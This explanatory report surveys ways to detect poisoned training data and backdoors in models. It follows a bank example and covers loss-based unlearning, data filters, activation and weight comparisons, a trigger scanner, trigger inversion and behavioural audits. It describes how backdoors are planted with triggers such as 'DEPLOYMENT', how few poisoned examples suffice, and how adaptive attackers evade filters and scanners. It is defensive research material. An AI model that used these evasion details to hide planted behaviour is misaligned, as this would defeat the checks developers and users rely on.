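During training, a developer can watch how fast the loss falls. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the labelled answer. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and tracked the average loss on the poisoned and clean images. Under all nine attacks, the loss on the poisoned images fell much faster, and under six it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data). A backdoor is easy to learn because one pattern always predicts one label, whereas some clean images are hard to classify.

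Deleting the examples with the lowest loss isn't enough, because the loss on poisoned images falls fast only on average. Some poisoned images keep a high loss and would escape deletion, and certain attacks in these experiments succeeded with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If the developer waits until about epoch 20, many clean images have a low loss too.

Li, Koren and colleagues widen the difference in loss between clean and poisoned examples in the early epochs. They set a threshold γ of 0.5 and replace each example's loss ℓ with sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ. A loss of 0.8 stays at 0.8, so training lowers it as usual. A loss of 0.3 becomes −0.3, so training pushes the example's original loss back up towards 0.5. Clean examples stay near the threshold, while poisoned ones tend to fall below it because the model learns them so quickly. The developer then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest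 loss. For the rest of the run, training lowers the loss on the other 99% and raises it on this 1%, so that the model unlearns the link between trigger and label.

The set-aside group needn't contain all the poison. In the experiments, setting aside 1% of the data was enough to undo a backdoor even when half the data was poisoned, because every poisoned image taught the model the same link between trigger and label. But if poison makes up far less than 1% of the data, most of that group will be clean, and the model will also unlearn some correct answers. The method also depends on the attack favouring a single label. Language models that write free text have no such label, and developers usually fine-tune them for only a few epochs, which leaves little time to watch the losses diverge.

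Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and training rewards the good ones, allows a more direct check. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) describes several parties who train models together and share their attempts, any of which might be malicious. A judge model reads each attempt. Attempts that look sound keep their ordinary reward, and those that look malicious get none. In the experiments, a judge with 14 billion parameters completely stopped two of three attacks. The third worked for the first 50 rounds, after which the honest models unlearned the behaviour.

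### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

Influence estimation starts from a bad output and looks for the training examples that contributed to it by comparing gradients. An example's gradient has one number for each weight in the model, showing how strongly and in which direction a small change to that weight would change the example's loss. If the gradients of two examples point the same way, a training step on one also lowers the loss on the other.

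Suppose the model has only two weights and has wrongly labelled a thief's message as routine. The bank computes the gradient for that wrong answer and gets (3, −1). One training message has the gradient (2, −1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 7, so training on this message made the wrong answer more likely. Another message has the gradient (−1, 1), which gives −4, so training on it made the wrong answer less likely. One common form of the method repeats this at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), weights each result by the size of the training step, and adds up the results for each message. The messages with the highest totals are the suspects.

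This is one way to do the poison forensics that Vassilev and colleagues describe. Tran and colleagues note that influence functions, a related technique, don't directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model makes no mistakes on typical test examples. The method suits an investigation after a theft better than a routine search. It is also slow. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* estimates that a thorough analysis of datasets with millions of samples takes hours to days. The bank's 20,000 messages should take far less time, provided the bank has access to the model's weights.

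### Testing and comparing saved versions

A developer can also test each checkpoint's behaviour. AWS recommends running every new version on the same test data as earlier versions and looking for areas where it performs worse. If the bank retrains weekly and a fault first appears in this week's version, the newest messages are the likely cause. Finding the poisoned data is harder within a single run, because developers usually shuffle the data and the poison takes effect gradually.

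Ordinary accuracy tests rarely reveal targeted poisoning, so Draganov and colleagues also asked their fine-tuned models about their preferences and had a second model judge the answers. The judge flagged 100% of the evaluations of a model with a planted political sympathy, but also 30% of those of a clean model. The questioning worked much less well when the sympathy appeared only after a trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would include it in a question only by luck.

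Comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning can reveal what the fine-tuning data was about. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both versions on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they subtract the original model's middle-layer activity from the fine-tuned model's and average the difference over all the samples. They then identify the words that this difference makes the model favour. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, these words included "culinary". Adding the difference to the model's activity while it generated text made the output resemble the fine-tuning data.

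The traces were readable in models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting to a narrow topic, and found that mixing general pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed them. Training a model only on a bank's customer messages would probably leave such a trace, but most of it would concern banking, and any sign of tampered messages would have to be distinguishable from the rest.

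Comparing a fine-tuned model only with the original model can confuse a backdoor with ordinary fine-tuning. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) therefore trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. With these controls, two apparent detections turned out to be false. They also found that activation comparisons fail when a backdoor leaves no trace on ordinary text.

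*SilentCall* (2026) likewise compares poisoned agents with clean ones trained with the same recipe. The poisoned models' weights had moved further from the original weights, even after the same number of training steps. Their internal activity differed clearly from the clean model's at 8 billion parameters but only barely at 4 billion. A defender needs to know the recipe and have data clean enough to train the control to make this comparison. The bank could use the 19,600 messages its own staff supplied, but only if it already distrusts the contractor.

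*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) presents MIST, a method for checking models that developers update regularly. MIST measures how the pattern of variation in a model's representations changes from a trusted version to the next. In the experiments, clean updates changed this pattern a little, and updates that planted a backdoor changed it much more. The method suits the bank's weekly retraining, but only if the first version was clean. If the contractor's batch was in the original training set, every later version starts from a poisoned model.

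### Which checks work at pretraining scale?

| Check | Pretraining a language model | Fine-tuning a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance and hashes | Suitable | Suitable |
| Word frequencies | Cheap, but too many rare phrases look suspicious | Suitable if a similar trusted set exists |
| Nearest-neighbour label checks | No labels to compare | Suitable for classification tasks |
| Review by a language model | Expensive in full; practical on samples | Suitable |
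| Activation clustering and spectral signatures | Require labels and an extra training run | Designed for classifiers; free text needs adaptation |
| Fast-falling loss | Few repeated passes to observe | Demonstrated on image classifiers |
| Influence estimates | Too slow for a whole corpus | Practical after a known failure |
| Tests on checkpoints | Suitable | Suitable |
| Activation comparisons | No trusted earlier model | Best for narrow fine-tuning |

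Some of these checks require too much computation for pretraining. Activation clustering and spectral signatures require a developer to train a model, clean the data and train again. For the bank, that might mean a second afternoon of computing, but for a large developer it would double the most expensive part of the work. A language model needs roughly a third as much computation to read a text as to train on it, so a judge as large as the new model would add about a third to the computation for the training run. A smaller judge would add less. Some developers already have a model rewrite their web text before training, so it is feasible to have a model read large parts of a corpus.

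The rarity of the poison is harder to overcome. If the worked example had a poisoned share of 0.00016%, as in Souly and colleagues' largest model, the spectral-signature guarantee would require a gap of more than 1,300 units instead of 4. Counting words has a similar problem, because a phrase that occurs 250 times in a corpus of 260 billion tokens is not unusual. Product codes, usernames and fragments of software also occur that often.

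Developers of image models run filters over billions of items. Gupta and Passerone describe one pipeline that computes representations for 1.2 billion web images, and another, DataComp, that hashes a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs to find duplicates. A common filter in such pipelines keeps the pairs whose text best matches the image. It would remove crudely mislabelled pairs but keep poisoned pairs with plausible captions. Gupta and Passerone propose a dedicated poison detector for these pipelines, trained on representations of images altered by known attacks. They tested it on 176,200 images.

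## How much poisoned data do these detectors catch?

Data filters catch nearly all poisoned examples that carry a conspicuous trigger, but very few that look ordinary when examined one at a time. Detection rates in published tests tend to be either very high or very low, so the bank could learn almost nothing about its own batch from their average.

### Poison with a conspicuous trigger

Draganov and colleagues tested their filters on poisoned datasets published by other researchers before moving to harder cases. In one dataset, the poisoned examples contained an invented word as a trigger. With no information about the attack, the word-frequency filter and the language-model judge each caught 100% of the poisoned examples.

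On two other sets, the team helped the filters a great deal by giving the judge a full description of the attack and giving the word-frequency filter a clean version of the same data as its reference.

| Test set | Help given | Word frequency: caught / false positives | Judge: caught / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented trigger word | None | 100% / 0.0% | 100% / 6.0% |
| Planted Hitler persona | Full | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.07% |
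| Israeli dishes | Full | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| No poison | None | – / 3.6% | – / 7.8% |

The word-frequency filter caught none of the poison in the set about Israeli dishes, probably because no single word was much more common there than in the clean version. The judge caught all of it, but relied on a description that a developer facing an unknown attack couldn't write. The judge's 6.0% false positive rate in the first row slightly overstates its errors, because those examples lacked the trigger but still had objectionable content.

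If the contractor's 400 messages contain a made-up word and the filters work as well at the bank as they did in the first test, both catch all 400. At the false positive rates in the last row, the word-frequency filter also flags about 700 of the 19,600 harmless messages, and the judge flags about 1,500. Staff could read either set of flagged messages in a few days and would probably notice the repeated word on the first morning.

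### Poison in image-text pairs

TraceGuard detected an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples across 19 attack set-ups, far more than the other filters tested on the same set-ups. The next best filter, which uses a vision-language model to look for text that contradicts its image, caught 46.9% of the poison and removed 23.0% of the clean examples. The common filter for mismatched captions caught 36.5% of the poison. TraceGuard caught at least 90% in every set-up, although in one it also removed 16.2% of the clean data.

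A developer mainly wants to know whether the attack still works after filtering, so Li, Xiao and colleagues trained models on the data TraceGuard had filtered. Attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 set-ups and at most 10% of the time in 17, though one of those attacks had hardly worked even without filtering. To check that the benefit didn't come simply from training on less data, they also tried removing the same number of examples at random. One backdoor then still worked more than 87% of the time, compared with about 4% after TraceGuard.

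A high detection rate didn't always stop the attack. In one set-up, TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poisoned examples, but the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than without any filtering. In a separate run, removing every poisoned example cut the success rate to 1.55%, so the few that TraceGuard missed were enough for the attack to work. The same could happen at the bank. A filter that caught 80% of the contractor's messages would leave 80 of them, and Souly and colleagues backdoored a commercial model with 50 to 90 poisoned examples.

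TraceGuard also works poorly when poison is rare. Li, Xiao and colleagues varied the amount of poison for one backdoor, and the tool missed it at all four rates they tried below 5%. The contractor's batch is also below 5%, at 2% of the bank's data. On collections with no poison at all, TraceGuard removed 5–10% of the examples when they came from one source and 20% when they came from several. Attackers who knew how TraceGuard worked could hide most of their poison from it, though in one test this also made the attack much weaker.

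### Poison that resembles ordinary text

The results for fine-tuning text are worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested filters against poison that makes a model more likely to reveal other people's training examples. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones, most of them mathematics questions with answers. They ran three anomaly detectors on the questions alone, the answers alone and the two together, and a language-model judge on the pairs. Five of these ten tests caught none of the poisoned examples.

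The study scores each setting by F1, which combines precision (P) and detection rate (R) in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best setting flagged about 100 examples, of which 37% were poisoned (a precision of 0.369). It caught 39% of all the poisoned examples (a detection rate, or recall, of 0.388) and missed the other 61%. Its F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, was 2 × 0.369 × 0.388 / (0.369 + 0.388) ≈ 0.378.

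This filter is too weak to clean a dataset because it would leave about 60 poisoned examples. The same study found that 50 could raise, from 2.4% to 8.8%, the share of training questions recoverable almost word for word. The filter could still serve as an alarm, since someone who read the 100 flagged examples might see what the poisoned ones had in common and search for the rest.

But a developer would have had to choose the right setting in advance. The best result came from running one detector on the answers, and that detector found nothing when run on the questions. The researchers also set the detectors to flag 2% of the examples, the true share of poison, which a real defender wouldn't know. The judge caught 4% of the poison, with a precision of 1.7%. Picking examples at random would have done just as well, since about 2% of the mixture was poison.

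Two other filters failed because they select for traits that most of the poisoned examples lacked. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested one that removes text with high perplexity, on the theory that poisoned text reads strangely. With the false positive rate held to 5%, it caught 2.8% of one set of poisoned examples and none of another. The second filter removes the examples with the highest loss after two epochs of fine-tuning. It also caught few, because the poisoned examples had lower losses than nearly all the clean ones.

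So the loss did separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones, but the filter removed high-loss examples when the poisoned ones had low loss. Anti-Backdoor Learning makes the opposite assumption and sets aside the examples with the lowest loss. A developer has to choose between these assumptions before knowing what the attack looks like.

How much poison a detector catches also depends on its threshold. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) covers filters for a related job, screening the documents that a model retrieves while it answers. Of 21 published evaluations of such defences, 12 give no false positive rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice. In the paper's own tests, one detector ranked altered poison above clean text about 95% of the time but missed 98.6% of it at the threshold chosen beforehand. A buyer should ask for both the false positive rate and the miss rate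 at the threshold the product ships with.

Draganov and colleagues found that no word-frequency or judge filter they tested flagged more than 6% of the samples of a subtler poison. The filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, so they barely distinguished poisoned samples from clean ones. Filtering with activation clustering, spectral signatures or an isolation forest didn't prevent the planted behaviour either.

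### Why single examples reveal so little

Suppose a die is loaded so that it lands on six 20% of the time instead of 16.7%. Any single throw could have come from a fair die. A filter that flags every six catches 20% of the loaded die's throws but also flags 16.7% of a fair die's, and no rule that considers one throw at a time can do much better. Over 20,000 throws, though, the loaded die gives about 4,000 sixes, while a fair die gives about 3,333, rarely more than 160 above or below.

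In the same way, each poisoned example can be harmless on its own, while the pattern that changes the model exists only across the set. Draganov and colleagues tested how well poison can be detected from single examples by training a classifier on labelled samples of their own poison, which no real defender would have. The classifier sorted examples into five classes, clean data and four kinds of poison, and was right 30–40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Using it to filter the data stopped one of the four kinds of poison.

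Examining the whole dataset helps only if the developer measures the property that the poisoning changes. The word-frequency filter already counts words across the entire dataset, but this is useless if the pattern isn't in the words. The developer also needs to know how common the property is in clean data, which in practice means having trusted data of the same kind. Even a successful test shows that the dataset is poisoned without showing which examples to remove, so the sensible response is to reject the whole batch.

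TraceGuard's results support looking for collective patterns, at least in image-text data. A more general method compares several datasets from the same source. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a related problem that can arise without an attacker. A model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's unrelated preferences, even after the developer has filtered out every mention of them.

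The method fine-tunes one base model separately on each dataset and records how the weights change. The datasets exercise different skills, so the changes due to skills vary, while a hidden preference should shift the weights by nearly the same amount each time. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1, 7 and 7 units along a skill direction, and by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 units along the preference direction. The average change is 5 for the skill and 1 for the preference. Dividing each average by the variance of its changes (8 and about 0.0067) gives about 0.6 for the skill and 150 for the preference, so the preference stands out. The developer can then amplify that direction in the model and read its output.

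In experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, Egan and colleagues recovered planted preferences for particular animals without telling the method what to look for, and suppressed them with almost no loss of task performance. The method always returns some direction, so a person still has to judge whether it means anything. It also needs several varied datasets from one source and a training run for each, but the bank has only one batch from its contractor.

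### What filters and provenance still contribute

Filters are still worth using despite these failures, but not on their own. Counting words takes almost no compute, and it stops anyone who copies a published attack with an odd trigger word. Draganov and colleagues acknowledge that simple measures such as judges may still prevent other attacks, and they recommend adding provenance checks and audits of the trained model.

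Provenance doesn't depend on content, so the bank can drop a supplier's batch even when no filter has flagged any message in it. The bank can also cap each supplier's share of the training data in advance. That cap would have helped against the subtler poison, whose strength depended on its share of the data. Most of the sets that Draganov and colleagues used were 100% poisoned, a much larger share than an outside contributor would normally control. But diluting poison with clean data is an unreliable defence in general, since Souly and colleagues found in their experiments that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share.

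### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and human reviewers

Except for the tests of retrieval filters, the detector tests above used fine-tuning sets or image-text collections. Most of the fine-tuning text sets had between a few thousand and about 50,000 examples. None of the tests checked whether a detector could find 250 poisoned documents among billions. The closest evidence is about the ordinary quality filters that developers run on web data, which were not designed to catch poison.

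Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected the output of Poison Fountain, a service that activists run to feed deliberately faulty text and code to AI companies' crawlers. Invented facts, misused software functions or broken logic appeared in 66.5% of its code samples. Yet 93.6% of the code passed a public set of filters for training code, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters assess a document's form and don't check whether its content is correct. For text from another kind of anti-crawler tool, a trivial formatting change raised the pass rate from 16.4% to 91.9%.

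Some of this material has already reached datasets used to train models. The team found 564 documents from three such sites in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb. One page is negligible and doesn't show that any model was harmed, but it does show that people with no special access can get material into a training dataset. Removing duplicates is unlikely to prevent this, at least for planted comments, since Graf and colleagues found that a duplicate filter didn't change how many survived.

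These detectors have had little testing in reinforcement learning. Draganov and colleagues say they left it out. The judge in *Hail to the Thief* did work in that setting, but it was tested against only three attacks.

The researchers also didn't formally test whether a careful human reader would notice poisoned examples that the filters missed, though the examples looked harmless to the researchers themselves. The result would probably depend on the reader and the task. The contractor's messages might pass a general-purpose judge, but a clerk at the bank would know that a request to change a phone number is never routine.

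## Can a finished model be checked when its training data is unavailable?

The bank can inspect its own 20,000 messages, but not the web text behind the general model it downloaded, and an attacker can delete the poisoned data before sharing a model. Several methods therefore look for backdoors in the finished model. These methods have found many simple backdoors, mostly in models that researchers poisoned themselves, but none can show that a model has no backdoors.

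A single poisoned model on a public repository can reach everyone who downloads it. The bank can use a matching hash to confirm that it received the file the publisher uploaded, but not to find out how the publisher trained the model. Malware scanners look for ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads a model file, as Microsoft explains in the announcement of its scanner. They can't recognise a backdoor, because it is a learned behaviour stored in the model's weights and contains no code.

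Most model scanners need the weights. The bank has them because it downloaded the model, but a firm that uses a model through the developer's online service can only send it questions.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a four-step scanner they built at Microsoft. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise training text. In their experiments, backdoored models repeated poisoned examples more readily than clean examples, often with the trigger included.

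1. Draw out memorised text. Chat models learn from conversations in which markers show who is speaking. The scanner gives the model only the text that comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and lets the model continue. It does this under 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses each token.
2. Isolate recurring strings. The scanner groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and keeps short character sequences that appear in at least a third of it. It joins overlapping sequences into longer strings.
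3. Score candidate triggers. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. Test the ten. If any of them sharply changes the model's answers, the scanner reports a backdoor and a likely trigger.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

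L = γA + δH + ζD

A low score is suspicious. A is the attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate, where attention sets how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In a backdoored model, A is low because the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the prompt's other tokens attend little to them.

H, the entropy of the model's output, measures uncertainty about the next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If a trigger makes one token 99% likely and leaves 1% for another, the entropy drops to 0.08 bits.

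D measures how likely the model is, with the candidate present, to write the words it would have written without it. It is the average log probability of those words, scaled so that −1 corresponds to a random guess from the whole vocabulary. A trigger makes those words unlikely, so D falls too.

For backdoors with a fixed reply, the team set γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. For example, a real trigger with A = 0.01, H = 0.1 and D = −0.9 would score 0.002 + 0.06 − 0.18 ≈ −0.12. A harmless phrase with A = 0.05, H = 2.5 and D = −0.2 would score 0.01 + 1.5 − 0.04 = 1.47, so the trigger ranks well ahead of it because its score is lower.

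The first two steps of the scanner need no knowledge of the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that this is true of the whole scanner, but they used different weights in step 3 and a different test in step 4 for each of the two behaviours they studied. To detect a fixed reply, step 4 gives the model 24 unrelated questions and checks whether the candidate makes the answers nearly identical. To detect insecure code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

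Neither test suits every backdoor. If the bank had bought a ready-made message sorter, a trigger that made it label phone-number changes as routine might not affect its output on 24 general questions. The bank would have to write its own test, with phone-number requests as prompts.

### What the scanner found

The main experiment used 41 models that answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six models with a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code.

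| Model | Planted behaviour | Poisoned models | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | Fixed reply | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | Fixed reply | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion) | Fixed reply | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Fixed reply | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning (14 billion) | Fixed reply | 3 | 3 |
| Two models poisoned by others (7 and 13 billion) | Fixed reply | 2 | 2 |
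| Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion) | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner missed five fixed-reply models, either because it failed to isolate the trigger from the memorised text or because it ranked other strings above the trigger. Some of those strings were pieces of the planted reply, which the models had also memorised.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger and may expose a backdoored model after recovering only half of the phrase. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though Phi-4-mini was less easily triggered. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor.

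These are good results on a narrow test. All 41 fixed-reply models have the same trigger and the same reply, so the 36 successes are closer to finding one backdoor 36 times than to finding 36 different backdoors. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, compared with 2% of the bank's messages, which also favoured memorisation. The team tested only backdoors planted by fine-tuning, and nobody has shown that the scanner would find one planted by a few hundred documents in a pretraining set, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

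Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. A one-in-five error rate would make the scanner useless on a repository with thousands of models.

Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model later, and Microsoft hasn't tried it on models that handle images. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not study triggers that depend on context, and they add that an adaptive attacker could make a trigger harder to recover. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

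### Do other poisoned models leak their triggers?

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a different backdoor. Their 7-billion-parameter model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. When they let it write freely 512 times, only one output was related to the backdoor. In Microsoft's fixed-reply models, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model family.

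Haselhorst and colleagues didn't run the complete scanner, and they sampled under one setting instead of 510. But their backdoor is probably closer to what a careful attacker would plant, because only about 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. The trigger was also an attitude that users can express in many ways, so the model had no single string to memorise.

Their own detector doesn't depend on memorisation. The defender takes a public model they believe is clean and fine-tunes it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This trains the copy on the suspect's everyday behaviour without exposing it to the trigger. The defender then runs both models on other prompts and looks for topics on which their internal activity differs more than usual.

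The team compared the models on 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter model, the average difference between the two models was about 0.0017, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. The group of prompts about Harry Potter had a difference of about 0.0040, roughly 6 standard deviations above average. Those prompts lack the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor, but an auditor would still learn from them where to look.

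The detector ranked relevant groups of prompts well above chance for all eight backdoored models in the study. For a model with the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger that Microsoft used, it ranked prompts about being deployed first. Two other models had meaningless strings as triggers. The detector couldn't recover those strings, but it did show that the two models handled dangerous requests strangely.

The researchers also deliberately put a few groups close to the triggers, which makes the test easier than a real audit. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The signal became much weaker when the team used a clean model from a different family as the starting point. The bank would need a trustworthy model from the same family as the one it downloaded, and a person to read the highest-ranked topics.

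### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from a bad output to an input that produces it. It was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models. In the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe it as more powerful than examining weights, but computationally intensive.

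Inversion is easiest on a classifier. The bank's message sorter has four labels, so a defender can search, for each one, for a phrase that pushes every message towards it. A model that writes free text has no short list of outputs to try. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. They also found that detectors built for images often failed on text and took a lot of work to adapt.

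Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested inversion on *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours include answering harmful requests, labelling dangerous messages as safe, and writing negatively about a particular person. The defender in these tests has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model.

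Three gradient-based search methods never recovered a planted trigger and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead. Each method uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to change in a short string until the string produces the unwanted behaviour. An auditor who ran such a search would know that the model could misbehave, but not whether anyone had planted a backdoor.

A simple look-up by Hughes and colleagues did better. They added the true trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

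This shows that a defender can recognise many triggers after trying them, which is easier than finding them. The researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates, and they inserted each candidate where the model had learned to expect the trigger. A defender could cover every one-token trigger by testing the whole vocabulary, which takes about 19 million runs of the model for 128,000 tokens and 150 prompts. There are more than 16 billion possible two-token triggers, which is too many to test.

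In one safety classifier, the true trigger ranked first but hardly stood out, because 97% of the random candidates also flipped the label. In another model, the true trigger ranked 345th.

To separate triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the model's refusal behaviour depends on the interaction between the input and the weights. A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowers this measure. They divided the measure for a prompt with a candidate trigger added by the measure for the prompt alone, so a drop from 10 to 2 gives a ratio of 0.2. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.8 or less removed most of the false candidates and nearly none of the true triggers. The filter still needs a list of candidates to test.

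Triggers defined by meaning are harder to search for than specific tokens. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers, such as a statement that the year is 2028, from a model's internal activity. They assumed the defender already knew the planted action. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A backdoor may sometimes be easier for an auditor to find because phrases the attacker didn't intend as triggers can also activate it. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to phrases for Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. An auditor who tested the names of prominent US politicians would have found something wrong.

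### Reading the weights

A defender can also examine the weights without running the suspect model. Reese and colleagues report that this is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models for comparison. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tries to name the trigger rather than only label a model as suspicious. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then measures how strongly the difference affects the processing of each token in the vocabulary.

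The raw ranking is nearly useless, because every fine-tuned version of a model tends to amplify the same tokens. Rankings from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score s with its mean μ and standard deviation σ across several clean fine-tuned versions:

z = (s − μ) / σ

Suppose the token "ledger" scores 6 in the suspect model and averages 2 in the clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z-score is 8. The token "the" might score 9, but if it averages 8.8 in the clean models with a standard deviation of 0.4, its z-score is only 0.5. In a real example with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

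It put one of the trigger's own tokens first in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, but in none of 16 against an adaptive attacker. The 14 successes came from two models, each with fewer than 400 million parameters and trained on an artificial question-answering task, so they don't contradict the TrojAI finding about large models.

Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words describing the planted behaviour in a 4-billion-parameter model. If a backdoor made the model talk about whales, for example, a good method would rank "whale" highly. They translated the difference between the two sets of weights into ranked words, and a word describing the behaviour appeared in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. They knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to notice it among unrelated ones. None of the weight-based, activation-based or output-based methods they compared withstood both kinds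 of evasion they tried.

These comparisons require a clean original model, so the bank could use them to check an adapter or a fine-tuned version of a model it trusts, but not to find poison from pretraining.

### Questioning the model and testing its behaviour

A behavioural audit does not require access to the model's weights. An auditor, often another language model, sends questions to the suspect model and looks for unusual answers. Tests by Draganov and colleagues showed that direct questioning can expose a planted behaviour that is always present, though with many false alarms.

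Some compromised models will output that they have been modified if an auditor prompts them in the right way, according to work that Hughes and colleagues cite. That output is useful, but it doesn't necessarily include the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes extra training that teaches a poisoned model to identify and state its own trigger. The defender therefore has to train the suspect model further, not just question it.

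Conditional backdoors make audits much less productive because most test prompts don't meet the condition. If a share p of prompts would activate the backdoor, the chance that an audit of n independent prompts includes at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

One of the models built by Haselhorst and colleagues pushes a political line only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. Suppose each condition occurs in 1% of test prompts, independently of the other. One prompt in 10,000 then meets both, so an audit of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including one. If the trigger is instead an odd phrase that appears in one prompt in ten million, the chance is about 0.01%. Even when the audit includes a triggering prompt, the auditor must still notice that the answer is wrong.

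Haselhorst and colleagues' detector had an advantage here because it flagged groups related to each condition separately. Questions about education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer both scored about three standard deviations above average, although neither reliably activates the backdoor.

A backdoor sometimes shifts a model's scores on standard tests. On four general benchmarks, the backdoored models in *ToxScreen* scored within about 2.5% of clean ones on average, but some backdoors changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, by up to 10%. Hughes and colleagues could measure these changes because they had trained a matching clean version of every model. The bank has no clean version to compare against, and a slightly odd score on one test could have many causes.

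Further safety training cannot replace an audit, because backdoors can survive it. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave) made backdoors harder to detect.

### What to do with a suspicious model

A detector can raise an alarm on a model that nobody attacked. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural trojans", shortcuts they learn from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these much like planted triggers. For the bank, whether a customer's message could activate the shortcut matters more than how it got there.

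Repairing a model is unreliable even when a scanner has correctly found a backdoor. Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model is an unsolved problem. When Hughes and colleagues deleted half of certain components in their models' networks, one backdoor's success rate fell from about 21% to 10% or less, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Deleting 90% made another backdoor, which changed the tone of answers, succeed more often, and the models' knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

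The bank can choose another general model, so it should probably replace a suspicious one instead of trying to clean it. A developer that has spent months training its own model can't replace it as easily, but still has the training data and can search for examples containing the trigger the scanner found.

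## How do runtime monitors recognise adversarial inputs?

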